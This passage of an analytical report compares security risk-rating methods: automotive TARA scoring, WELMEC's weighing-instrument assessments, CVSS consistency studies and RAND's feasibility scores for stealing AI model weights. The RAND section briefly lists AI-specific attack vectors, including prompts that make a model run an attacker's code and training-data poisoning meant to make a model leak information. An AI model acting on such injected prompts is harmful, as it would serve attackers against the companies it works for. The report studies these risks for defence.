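HEAVENS has no time score, so the paper sets time at half the sum of the other four factors. It compares the methods on all 256 combinations of levels for those factors. It reports the same rating for 189 combinations and a one-level difference for the other 67, and concludes that HEAVENS is an appropriate substitute.

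Their counts don't fit their own rule, which sets time at half the sum of the other factors. Under that rule, 150 of the 256 combinations score 25 points or more, which means very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives that rating to at most 35, so the methods must disagree on at least 115 combinations. Some ratings differ by two levels. For example, an attack that needs an expert, confidential knowledge and bespoke equipment scores 20 points before time is added and 30 after, so its feasibility is very low, but HEAVENS rates it as medium.

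Even with correct counts, the comparison would leave out the cases where time matters most. If a layman runs a free password-guessing program for five months, the standard's table gives 17 points and medium feasibility, while HEAVENS gives 0 points and high feasibility. The comparison calculates time from the other factors, which amounts to assuming that such attacks don't occur.

If many companies use HEAVENS and others use one of the three recommended methods, a "low" rating from one supplier may not mean the same as a "low" rating from another. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect the three recommended methods to give different results.

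### Additions in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Breier and Hou still analysed the 2021 edition, although a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, was close to publication. The companion document develops the standard's cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thorough the engineering work has to be. The 2021 edition's example derives these levels from impact and attack vector, so parts exposed only to physical attacks get the lowest level available for their impact rating.

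The new document also introduces *targeted attack feasibility*, the feasibility rating an attack should have once protections are in place. In December 2025 the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025) expected the concept to appear in an informative annex. A carmaker could then ask a supplier for a part on which a given attack is rated low or lower, much as a Common Criteria security target specifies the attacker a product must withstand. The request would mean little unless both companies used the same rating method and made the same assumptions about the attacker.

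### Fleets, patches and attacks with several parts

In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) criticises the use of the smart-card tables for connected devices. Several of his objections also apply to cars, although his slides don't discuss cars.

One limitation is that the five attack potential factors measure the effort of an attack, not the number of devices it reaches. If each device has its own key, stealing one key breaks one device, but O'Donoghue considers an attack catastrophic if it then spreads easily to others. The car standard's impact scale doesn't account for the number of devices either, because its safety levels grade how badly people are hurt, not how many. A remote attack with medium feasibility and severe impact has a risk of 4 whether it works on one car or a million.

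EVITA's impact scale distinguished harm to one vehicle from harm to several. ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies add impact categories, such as the size of the affected fleet or the maker's own losses in a recall. Breier and Hou instead demand stronger evidence of resistance if an attack on one unit helps with attacks on others. Makers can also remove the problem by design. In the gateway example, replacing the shared diagnostic secret with certificates would leave nothing on one car that could unlock the others.

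O'Donoghue also notes that makers regularly patch connected devices, while smart cards are hard to update. No factor directly measures how long a weakness stays unpatched. The key-fob attack works only on fobs without the fix, so its score does not apply to cars that have received the fix. An assessor could treat fast patching as a short window of opportunity, but only if the updates reach the cars. Pickford and colleagues describe attacks that block updates or restore old software with known flaws. Cars can also stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attackers time to learn published techniques. Breier and Hou therefore want engineers to reopen a rating whenever someone publishes an attack on a related component.

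Finally, O'Donoghue objects that the tables hardly account for attacks with several parts. His example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm chip for Android devices, which combined four vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability would score 6 to 8 points for identification on the smart-card table. Counting only the hardest gives at most 8 points, while adding all four gives 24 to 32.

Car engineers have rated multi-step attacks in several ways, which can give the same attack very different ratings. EVITA gives the attack the feasibility of its hardest step, while *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds up the points of all the necessary steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool, DefenseWeaver, that scores each step on the five factors and works up from the first steps to a rating for the whole attack.

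## Whether different assessors reach the same score

Published scores for the same attack on a car can differ by 20 points, but they come from teams that worked separately and assumed different attackers. A fairer test of reproducibility is to train several assessors in one method and give them all the same product. *Formalization of Software Risk Assessment Results in Legal Metrology* (Esche, Salwiczek and Grasso Toro, 2019) reports such a test among organisations that approve measuring instruments in Europe.

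### Five bodies and two weighing systems

A company that wants to sell a measuring instrument in the EU usually needs the approval of a *notified body*, an organisation that checks products against EU law. The company submits a risk assessment, and the notified body decides whether it is good enough. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute and a notified body, had developed a method for these assessments that uses the points in ISO/IEC 18045. WELMEC's software working group wanted to know whether the method was objective and reproducible, so five notified bodies tried it. Esche and Salwiczek work for PTB, so they were reporting on their own institute's method.

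Assessors from all five bodies took part in a training exercise and then assessed two invented systems. In one, sensors send weight readings over encrypted Wi-Fi to software in the manufacturer's cloud, which passes the results to phones and printers. CECIP, the association of European weighing-equipment makers, proposed this system as an example of what the industry would soon sell. Its complexity made mistakes more likely, so the bodies also assessed a simple weighbridge for trucks. The weighbridge has two load cells, two units that interpret their signals, and a terminal with a small screen and eight buttons. Physical seals protect all the connections.

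The bodies considered two threats to each system: an attacker introducing false measurement results, and an attacker modifying or replacing the software critical for measuring. For each threat, every body had to find at least one attack that would carry it out and score that attack on the five factors. The total gave a probability score from 5 (very easy attack) to 1 (very hard attack), as in WELMEC's current guide.

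| System and threat | Body 1 | Body 2 | Body 3 | Body 4 | Body 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud system, false measurements | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud system, changed software | 2 | 1 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Weighbridge, false measurements | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighbridge, changed software | 1 | – | 3 | – | 3 |

Only three bodies rated all four cases, so the whole test produced 16 ratings.

The bodies disagreed most about changed software on the cloud system, where no two gave the same score. Body 3's total was at most 9 points and body 2's was at least 24. All four bodies thought the attack would have a lasting effect, so the risk scores were the same as the probability scores. Under the risk classes in WELMEC's 2026 guide, the design would be acceptable only in the least strict class with body 3's rating, but in all six with body 2's.

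At the time, PTB asked manufacturers for more protection if the risk was 4 or 5. By that rule, three of the five bodies would have asked for changes to the cloud system because of the risk of false measurements. All five would have passed the weighbridge, because none of its risk scores was above 3. With a stricter limit of 2, only body 1 would have passed it.

### Comparing the results with chance

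The table contains 25 pairs of scores, each given by two bodies to the same case. The scores match in 7 pairs (28%). Whether that is good depends on how often they would match by chance.

*Fleiss' kappa* is a statistic that corrects for luck when several people sort the same cases into categories. If A is the share of pairs that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

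A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. C is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the overall mix would match. The 16 ratings consist of three 1s, two 2s, seven 3s, three 4s and one 5, so C is (3² + 2² + 7² + 3² + 1²) / 16², or 28%. The bodies therefore agreed about as often as chance would predict, and kappa is about 0.

This calculation is rough because the standard formula assumes that every case has the same number of ratings. Kappa also treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. But counting scores one step apart as agreement doesn't improve the result, since 60% of the pairs are within one step and about 63% would be if the scores were drawn at random.

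A few ratings have a large influence on kappa in such a small sample. Without body 2, kappa would rise to about 0.09, which is still low. The four cases may also have been too similar for a good test. If they were all about equally hard to attack, even careful assessors could get a low kappa, because small disagreements would be as large as the real differences between cases.

### Different attacks under the same threat

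The bodies often scored different attacks, so their low agreement doesn't show that they would give the same attack different points. Esche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the threats, such as "modifies or replaces", which covers anything from a small change to a complete rewrite. On the cloud system, body 3 scored a small modification, while body 1 scored a full redevelopment, which takes more time and expertise. On the weighbridge, bodies 3 and 5 considered a simple modification, while body 1 assumed that the attacker would write new software and then replace the original.

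An attacker could also carry out the threat of false measurements in several ways. On the cloud system, the attacker could submit false results with a valid checksum from a trusted source, or manipulate data inside the encrypted Wi-Fi, which is much harder. On the weighbridge, bodies 3, 4 and 5 chose attacks with a lasting effect, such as replacing a sensor. Body 1 chose an attack that needs specialised software and that the attacker has to repeat for every measurement.

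Loose wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Only the easiest successful attack counts, so if a small modification can falsify the measurements, the difficulty of a complete rewrite is irrelevant. The instructions may have contributed to the problem by asking for at least one attack rather than the easiest one.

If all the attacks would work and all the scores are right, the correct rating for each case is the highest probability score that any body gave. Those ratings are 4 and 5 for the two cloud system cases and 3 for both weighbridge cases. Body 3 gave the highest score in all four cases, body 1 in one and body 2 in none. Body 2 may have scored its own attacks correctly and still rated the cloud system wrongly, because it missed easier attacks.

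Body 3 may be good at finding easy attacks, or it may tend to give low totals, and the published results don't show which. Telling these apart would require two separate tests. In one, assessors would get a product and a threat, and the organisers would compare the attacks the assessors found. In the other, every assessor would score the same written attack. The 2019 comparison combined the two tasks, so it measures the reproducibility of the whole procedure but not of the scoring alone.

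The distinction matters because, as with the broken chips, clearer definitions could correct wrong points but not a missed attack.

### Similar totals for different reasons

Some of the agreement in the table is also weaker than it looks. For false measurements on the cloud system, four of the five bodies had totals between 11 and 17. Bodies 1, 3 and 4 all gave a probability score of 4, which covers totals from 10 to 13, so the 17 must be body 5's. That is 4 to 6 points above the other three, and a layman and an expert differ by 6 points. The probability scores, which Esche and colleagues describe as very close, are close partly because each score covers a range of totals.

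The factor scores behind these totals also differed. Between bodies 4 and 5, differences in expertise and time offset each other. For the weighbridge, the bodies assumed attackers ranging from a layman with restricted information to an expert with only public information. Bodies 3, 4 and 5 still reached similar totals and identical risk scores.

Suppose the restricted information is a manual that comes with the weighbridge, and the manufacturer later puts it on its website. The layman's attack becomes 3 points easier, and the expert's stays the same. Two assessors who had agreed on the total would now disagree, although neither had changed their mind. They would also have given the manufacturer different advice, because keeping the manual private only helps against the layman.

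### Precise threats, reference attacks and written reasons

After the comparison, the bodies met to review their results and could explain why they considered some attacks unlikely and some scores wrong. Chip laboratories have regular working groups for such discussions, but Esche and colleagues thought notified bodies were unlikely to discuss individual manufacturers' assessments with each other. New examiners also wouldn't know what earlier ones had agreed.

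They therefore proposed an assessment template. Assessors have to word each threat precisely, describe the attack, and give a written reason for each factor's score. They can compare their attack with reference attacks that have already been scored. If they disagree about a complicated attack, they can split it into steps and score those.

Written reasons mainly make ratings more transparent, because a second assessor can see where a disagreement lies. Precise threats and reference attacks could also make ratings more reproducible, because they influence the assessor before the scoring is finished. Esche and colleagues say that the template won't guarantee uniform results, and that scores will be biased as long as they depend on human creativity and judgement.

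WELMEC's 2026 guide adopts all three remedies. A threat must name the asset and the property the attacker would violate, such as the authenticity of a measurement. Assessors must consider at least the common attacks in WELMEC's companion *Software Guide* (2026). For instruments in the three strictest risk classes, they should look for additional attacks, and the examiner checks whether simpler alternatives exist. This check addresses the main weakness of the 2019 comparison, where nobody had to justify choosing a difficult attack.

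The guide's scored examples serve as reference attacks. One of them, forging a measurement protected by a checksum, has the same factor scores as in the 2019 paper. The form for recording scores has a column for justifying them, and the examiner must check that the points match the justification. WELMEC also recommends that people with different jobs, such as design, testing and customer support, do the assessment together.

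Manufacturers can avoid scoring by using a design that WELMEC has already accepted for their type of instrument. This may be the most reliable way to get consistent decisions, because nobody has to estimate an attacker's effort again, but it only works for familiar designs.

### Problems in the 2026 guide

A reference attack can make ratings more consistent only if assessors understand how it was scored. The guide's encryption example, which totals 24 points, doesn't meet that standard. The instrument uses RC5, a cipher in which both sides share one secret key. But the attacker is described as calculating a private key from a public RSA key, and RC5 has no public key. The justification also doesn't explain the 3 points for knowledge.

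The example's 10 points for access are also hard to defend. WELMEC's reason is that the attacker can only change data during transmission. But under the guide's definitions, 10 points are for attacks that need more than a month of direct access and whose detection is highly probable. An assessor who thought the access was moderate would give 4 points, for a total of 18. The risk would rise from 2 to 3, and the design would no longer be acceptable in class D. Assessors who copy the example's access score may agree with each other, but they would be repeating a doubtful judgement.

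Some definitions can be read in more than one way. For attacks of up to two weeks, WELMEC assumes an attacker who already has the necessary expertise, knowledge and equipment. From the one-month level up, in most definitions the attacker lacks some of these or lacks access. One assessor could include months of learning in the time score, while another could assume a trained attacker and give points for expertise instead. A third might score both the learning time and the expertise, which would count the missing skill twice. The definition of easy access describes access that "does have to last longer than a day", where the word "not" is presumably missing.

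The WELMEC guide states that "basically, there is no wrong motivation score" for its optional adjustment for an attacker's motive, as long as the assessor documents the choice. The adjustment can add 12 points to the score of the password attack described earlier, so two assessors could follow the guide correctly, explain their choices fully and still put the same attack in different bands.

Esche and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the working group was running a second round of assessments with the new template. Searches have found no results from that round, and the 2026 guide doesn't report any test of whether assessors agree. WELMEC's *Working Group 7* gives one of its subgroups the continuous task of validating the guides in practice and removing ambiguities. There is no evidence yet on whether the three remedies make assessors agree more often.

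### Does more structure help?

Splitting an attack into steps makes an assessor's assumptions easier to see. Esche and Grasso Toro did this in *Developing Defense Strategies from Attack Probability Trees in Software Risk Assessment* for Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets a program read memory it shouldn't have access to. In their example, the attacker uses Meltdown to steal a measuring instrument's signing key and forge results. The step of getting code to run through a weakness in the operating system scores 15 points if the attacker has critical knowledge of where the key is, and 17 if the attacker has less inside knowledge but more skill and time. Writing the Meltdown program scores 13 if the attacker does it alone, and 10 with somebody else's code.

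Esche and Grasso Toro use the lower score for each step and combine the steps into a total of 23. But the total would be only 21 with the 17-point version of the operating-system step. That version needs an expert, but other steps need one anyway, and it reduces the score for knowledge by 4 points while adding only 2 for time. Both totals are in the same band, so the verdict doesn't change, but an assessor who considered the attack as a whole could get a different number from one who scored it step by step.

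Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg tested another kind of structure in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*. Fourteen researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated 23 threats to a fictional company's payment software. They rated each threat twice, once from a plain description and once from a table with separate fields for the attacker, the weakness, the action, the asset and the consequences. Half started with the plain descriptions and half with the tables, and they switched formats after one to two weeks.

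The tables didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement was slightly higher with plain text, but the difference was within the margin of error. The three people who rated their own expertise highest seemed to agree more when they used the tables, but three people are too few to confirm this.

This is only indirect evidence about WELMEC's remedies. The researchers rated how probable and how severe each threat was, not how much effort an attack would take. Both formats also described the same carefully prepared threats, so the test compared layouts and doesn't show what happens when a vague threat is made precise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed form will make assessors agree.

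### When everyone rates the same flaw

A survey of CVSS users comes closer to separating the scoring from the search for an attack. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, recruited 196 people who use CVSS to score software flaws. Each participant received written descriptions of four flaws, from a set of eight, so nobody had to discover anything. Three of the questions that make up a CVSS score led to inconsistent answers:

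| Question | Flaw | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker exploit the flaw? | Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network |
| | Interception of a banking app's connection | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network |
| Does a user have to do something? | Malicious link to a vulnerable website | 76% yes |
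| | Malicious script stored on a website | 58% yes |
| Does the flaw affect anything beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes, each time |

Official examples already covered some of these questions. For a script stored on a website, the CVSS documentation says that the victim has to visit the page, so the correct answer is yes, but only 58% of the participants gave that answer. About 30% of the participants had never read the documentation. Those who consulted it when they scored flaws at work did better in the survey, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference. WELMEC's reference attacks could have the same problem, since they can only help assessors who look at them.

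One participant arbitrarily chose "physical" as the attack vector to lower the overall score to a level that seemed right. Assessors could do the same with attack potential by deciding on a band first and then assigning points to reach it. The published factor scores would appear to explain the rating but wouldn't be the real reasons for it. A written justification for each factor makes this harder to hide because readers can check whether it supports the points.

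Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one repeated flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. Some of the disagreement between assessors therefore comes from individuals scoring the same flaw differently at different times, rather than from lasting differences of opinion. The 2019 comparison had no repeat, so nobody knows how stable the notified bodies' scores were.

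Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had described as contentious, so the survey probably overstates the inconsistency of CVSS in general. The participants also had only short descriptions, and in daily work they would usually know more about the product. A disagreement over one question may not change the final label either. In the official examples, the Acrobat and Chrome flaws differ only in where the attacker can exploit them from, and their scores of 7.8 and 8.8 both count as high severity.

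The survey covers CVSS, which rates how severe a known flaw is, so it doesn't test attack potential. CVSS includes the damage and has no separate scores for the attacker's time, expertise, inside knowledge or equipment. Even so, the survey makes it less plausible that assessors would agree if they all considered the same attack.

### Twenty experts and the limits of large panels

*On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (2017) describes a study in which 20 security experts assessed the need for confidentiality, integrity and availability in 45 scenarios. In each, a drone and a ground station exchanged control signals or other data. The experts' agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 13.8% to 20.1% depending on the scenario. It was higher in scenarios where most of them thought tight security was necessary.

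The figures of 14% to 20% are presumably kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, so the share of cases in which two experts gave the same answer would be higher. If the experts had used three possible ratings equally often, for example, a third of the pairs would match by chance. A kappa of 0.138 to 0.201 would then mean that 43% to 47% of the pairs matched, which is only slightly better than chance.

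Kappa also depends on how often people use each rating. If 90% of all ratings are "high", two random ratings match 82% of the time, so assessors who agree in 85% of cases get a kappa of only 0.17. This makes it risky to compare kappa values from different studies.

Wunder and colleagues also used Finn's coefficient, which treats disagreement as smaller when the answers are closer together on a scale. Opinions were divided about as evenly on the banking app as on Acrobat, but the coefficient was 0.75 for the banking app and 0.21 for Acrobat. The values differ because "adjacent network" is next to "network" on the CVSS scale, while "local" is further away.

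The drone study's ratings are even less like attack potential scores than the CVSS survey's. The experts judged how much protection the data needed, not how hard it would be for an attacker to get past that protection. Low agreement on the first question doesn't imply low agreement on the second, which has more concrete definitions and involves facts that evaluators can look up, such as the price of an oscilloscope.

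The study's findings about panels may carry over more easily. Small panels were less reliable, but reliability stopped improving beyond ten experts. Fourteen of the 20 experts were biased towards a particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more. The study recommends testing experts on simple practice problems and looking for groups whose members agree. Choosing experts this way would make ratings more reproducible, but perhaps not more accurate, because people who agree may share the same mistake.

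A large panel can produce a steady average even when its members' individual ratings are unreliable. In the Swedish test, Karlzén and colleagues measured the reliability of probability ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect. For plain descriptions, a single person's ratings were very unreliable, with a value between 0.06 and 0.28, while the average of all fourteen people had a value between 0.46 and 0.85. The averages of two similar panels would therefore probably be closer to each other than the ratings of any two members. The average doesn't show how far apart the members were, or whether they had the same attack in mind, so a panel that publishes only its average can be fairly reproducible without being transparent.

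## RAND's feasibility ratings for stealing model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives 190 scores, one for each combination of 38 attacks and five classes of attacker. The scores are panel averages based on the opinions of 32 experts. Each score estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, not how much effort it takes.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes *operational capacities* and sizes each one by the largest operation that belongs in it:

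| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
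| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

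The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Each figure is for a single operation, so one organisation can fall into several classes. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it makes a half-hearted attempt on a low-priority target. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

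Each class covers all attacks between the ceiling of the class below and its own. Two professionals who spend three months and $50,000 on an attack exceed OC2, so they fall into OC3, as does a syndicate with $1 million. RAND also puts insiders in OC3 because it considers the investment needed to stop them comparable, although the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher with legitimate access is therefore in the same class as ten hackers with none. Attack potential scoring would give the hackers many more points for access than the researcher.

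RAND acknowledges that its scale simplifies differences in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. It advises readers to pick the class that best fits the attacker they expect and to adjust their defences where that attacker differs from the class.

### The 38 attack vectors

RAND calls each way of getting at the weights an *attack vector* and sorts the vectors into nine categories:

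| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw for which the company hasn't installed the update |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into granting access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
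| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes a model run the attacker's code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The researchers listed a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. Without such evidence, they still listed it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that aren't public. The last rule lets the list include attacks that a search of public sources would miss, but readers have to rely on the experts' testimony for them.

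A RAND vector is usually one step of an attack path, and it can cover attacks of very different difficulty. Social engineering, for instance, includes both mass emails with a malicious link and a months-long deception of one engineer. An expert thinking of the emails will give amateurs a higher score than one thinking of the deception. Vaguely described threats caused the same problem when five notified bodies assessed weighing systems.

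### What a score means

A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 for 20–40%, 3 for 40–60%, 4 for 60–80% and 5 for more than 80%. These are the scores for five of the vectors:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking non-updated software | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
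| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even an amateur has about a 50 percent chance of exploiting unpatched software. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical signals such as the emissions used in EUCLEAK, are hard even for the strongest states. The feasibility rating for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3.

The percentages describe a single operation against an average technology company that uses only widely available security products, such as multifactor authentication and commercial network protection. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if further steps are necessary, so taking over an employee's computer that has no useful permissions doesn't count.

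When an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumes the company has that defence. For example, it scores the vector for penetrating physical hardware security 1-1-1-2-3, regardless of how secure the hardware is. A chip that barely meets AVA_VAN.3 and one that meets AVA_VAN.5 would get the same score, although the main purpose of attack potential scoring is to tell such chips apart.

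Each percentage is the chance that three conditions all hold: the weakness exists at the company, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. If the chances of these are 40%, 90% and 90%, multiplying them gives 32%, which is a score of 2. The score is the same if the weakness is 90% likely to exist but the attacker is only 40% likely to be willing. In the first case the company should look for the weakness, whereas in the second its safety depends on the attacker's restraint, which a political crisis could end.

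Military takeover's score of 2 makes sense mainly because few governments would start an armed conflict over a model. An army that can plan for years and spend $1 billion could presumably seize an office building or a data centre. Unlike Common Criteria, RAND counts motive in every score, but it doesn't report motive separately.

The chance per operation can also understate the danger from many attempts. A vector with a 10% chance of success and one with a 1% chance would both score 1. If 20 attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for the first vector and 18% for the second.

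Readers also cannot multiply scores to find the chance of a complete theft, because the score for a later step already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out the attacks that must come before it. If three necessary steps each score 4, the product is between 22% and 51%, but this counts the same difficulty twice. RAND scores each attack vector in isolation and leaves the attacker's skill at combining them to the experts' general judgement.

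### Who sets the score for a class

RAND explains that each score represents the actor in the class most capable of that attack, but a note under the table describes the chance of success for "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. These readings can give different scores. If half the actors in OC3 had a 70% chance of success and the other half had a 20% chance, the score would be 4 for the most capable actor but 3 for an arbitrary one, whose chance would be 45%.

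The difference matters most for OC3 because it includes gangs, terrorists and insiders. If each score reflects the most capable actor, the OC3 column describes a composite attacker with a syndicate's hacking skills and an employee's access, which would overrate any real member of the class. The 4 for bribes and cooperation could refer to a gang that pays an employee or to an employee who already wants to help, and a company would defend against the two differently.

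OC3 is also where the scores rise most:

| Number of vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 (up to 20%) | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of 4 or 5 (60% or more) | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The rise from OC2 to OC3 comes partly from the hundredfold budget and partly from the insiders, but the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

According to RAND's text, eight vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, while the table has nine. Readers can spot the discrepancy because RAND published the whole table, but they can't tell whether the text has a counting error or a score changed late in the work.

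### How the scores affect security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, requiring only that a system can "plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The researchers first placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the corresponding vector, then adjusted the levels in consultation with the experts, for example to provide several layers of protection.

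By this rule, defences against attacks on software that hasn't been updated start at SL1, and RAND's benchmarks do include moderately frequent updates at SL1, frequent ones at SL2 and very frequent ones at SL3. Defences against bribery start at SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Defences against side channels start at SL4.

The rule makes the boundary between 1 and 2 far more important than the others. If the estimated chance of a side-channel attack by OC3 rose from 15% to 25%, the starting level for the defences would drop from SL4 to SL3. A further rise to 75% would not change the level. RAND describes attacks that score 1 as likely infeasible, but a score of 1 can mean a chance of nearly 20%, which is high for an asset that a company can't recover once it is stolen.

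### How RAND arrived at the scores

The 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The other 18 were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats.

The experts first estimated feasibility on the five-point scale. The researchers then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and later held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores. All the experts received the same definition of success, which is an advantage over methods that leave assessors to interpret the question.

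Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it makes agreement hard to measure because an expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject. People who see a tentative score also tend to stay close to it, so the experts may have appeared to agree more in later rounds than they did at the start.

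Some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate ordinary averages and calls the table a "conceptual average" of expert opinion. Another team with the same interview notes might assign different scores, especially near the boundary between two bands.

The researchers also set aside claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attackers couldn't do something its members had repeatedly done. This is sensible, but it probably raises the scores, because a known case can show that an estimate is too low, while hardly any evidence could show that an intelligence agency lacks a capability.

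RAND doesn't publish individual ratings, the number of experts behind each score, how much they disagreed, or their reasons. The 3 for side-channel attacks by OC5 could mean that every expert thought the chance was about even, or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 5. A company might accept the risk in the first case and commission tests in the second. The study of drone security experts found that panels became more reliable as they grew to about ten members, but readers can't tell whether any of RAND's scores came from that many experts.

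RAND defines the classes, the scores, the victim and what counts as success, and it publishes its interview questions and real-world examples. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, repeats the examples for bribes and cooperation. They include Robert Hanssen, who spied for money; Ana Montes, whose recruiters appealed to her political views; and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China in exchange for bribes.

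These cases prove that states recruit insiders, but they don't show whether OC4 should score 4 or 5, because nobody knows how many people refused similar offers. The cases also come from government, where security checks and penalties differ from those at an average technology company.

In principle, researchers could check RAND's scores against outcomes more directly than they could check a sum of points. If a score of 4 is right, 60% to 80% of such operations should succeed. Checking this would require a record of failed and undiscovered attempts as well as successful ones, and only the attackers have anything close to that.

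### Where the experts disagreed

RAND reports how expert opinion varied by category but gives no figures. The experts mostly agreed about the four categories of ordinary digital attack, which contain 15 vectors. Their answers varied widely on the 18 vectors that involve nontrivial access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains or human intelligence. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks and over direct access to large numbers of *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the maker and the security community don't yet know about.

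Most experts agreed that nobody could be very certain about the five AI-specific vectors. The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND marks these vectors, along with social engineering and password cracking, as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly.

Across all vectors, opinions were closer for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. The least settled scores are therefore those for the two strongest classes in the four disputed categories. These are 36 of the 190 scores, and they matter most for judging whether a state could steal a model. The table does not mark them as less settled than other scores, such as the 3 for amateurs attacking non-updated software.

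Experts may disagree because they know different things. Someone who has worked for an intelligence service may have seen an attack that others consider theoretical, and may be forbidden to describe it. The experts may also have pictured different attacks, since "side-channel attacks" could mean measuring a chip from a few millimetres away or picking up a screen's emissions from outside the building. Points for access and equipment would show which attack each expert had in mind, but not what an expert had to keep secret.

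RAND thinks its scores are more likely to be too low than too high. States probably have methods the experts don't know about, and they can reuse tools they have already paid for, so they can spend less on an attack than its full cost. RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company would be in a much weaker position if its own government used state powers against it.

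### The 2026 study of algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's framework to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An insight may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation, while the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. The researchers drew on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. They interviewed eight experts individually.

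The study keeps the five attacker classes and the nine categories but lists 44 vectors. By its count, 38 come from the earlier report and six are new: former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that the model later leaks information.

Both lists have 38 vectors, but only about 30 match. Eight vectors in the newer list, including seduction and the removal of storage devices, have no clear counterpart in the 2024 table. Eight from the 2024 table are missing from the newer list, including large-scale access to zero-days, on which the 2024 experts were divided. Even with both sets of scores, a reader couldn't compare the studies row by row.

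The new scores don't seem to be in the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee to part of the sensitive information. The report's list of tables contains no table of scores. The study doesn't revise the 2024 ratings for weights, so RAND's weight security levels still rely on them.

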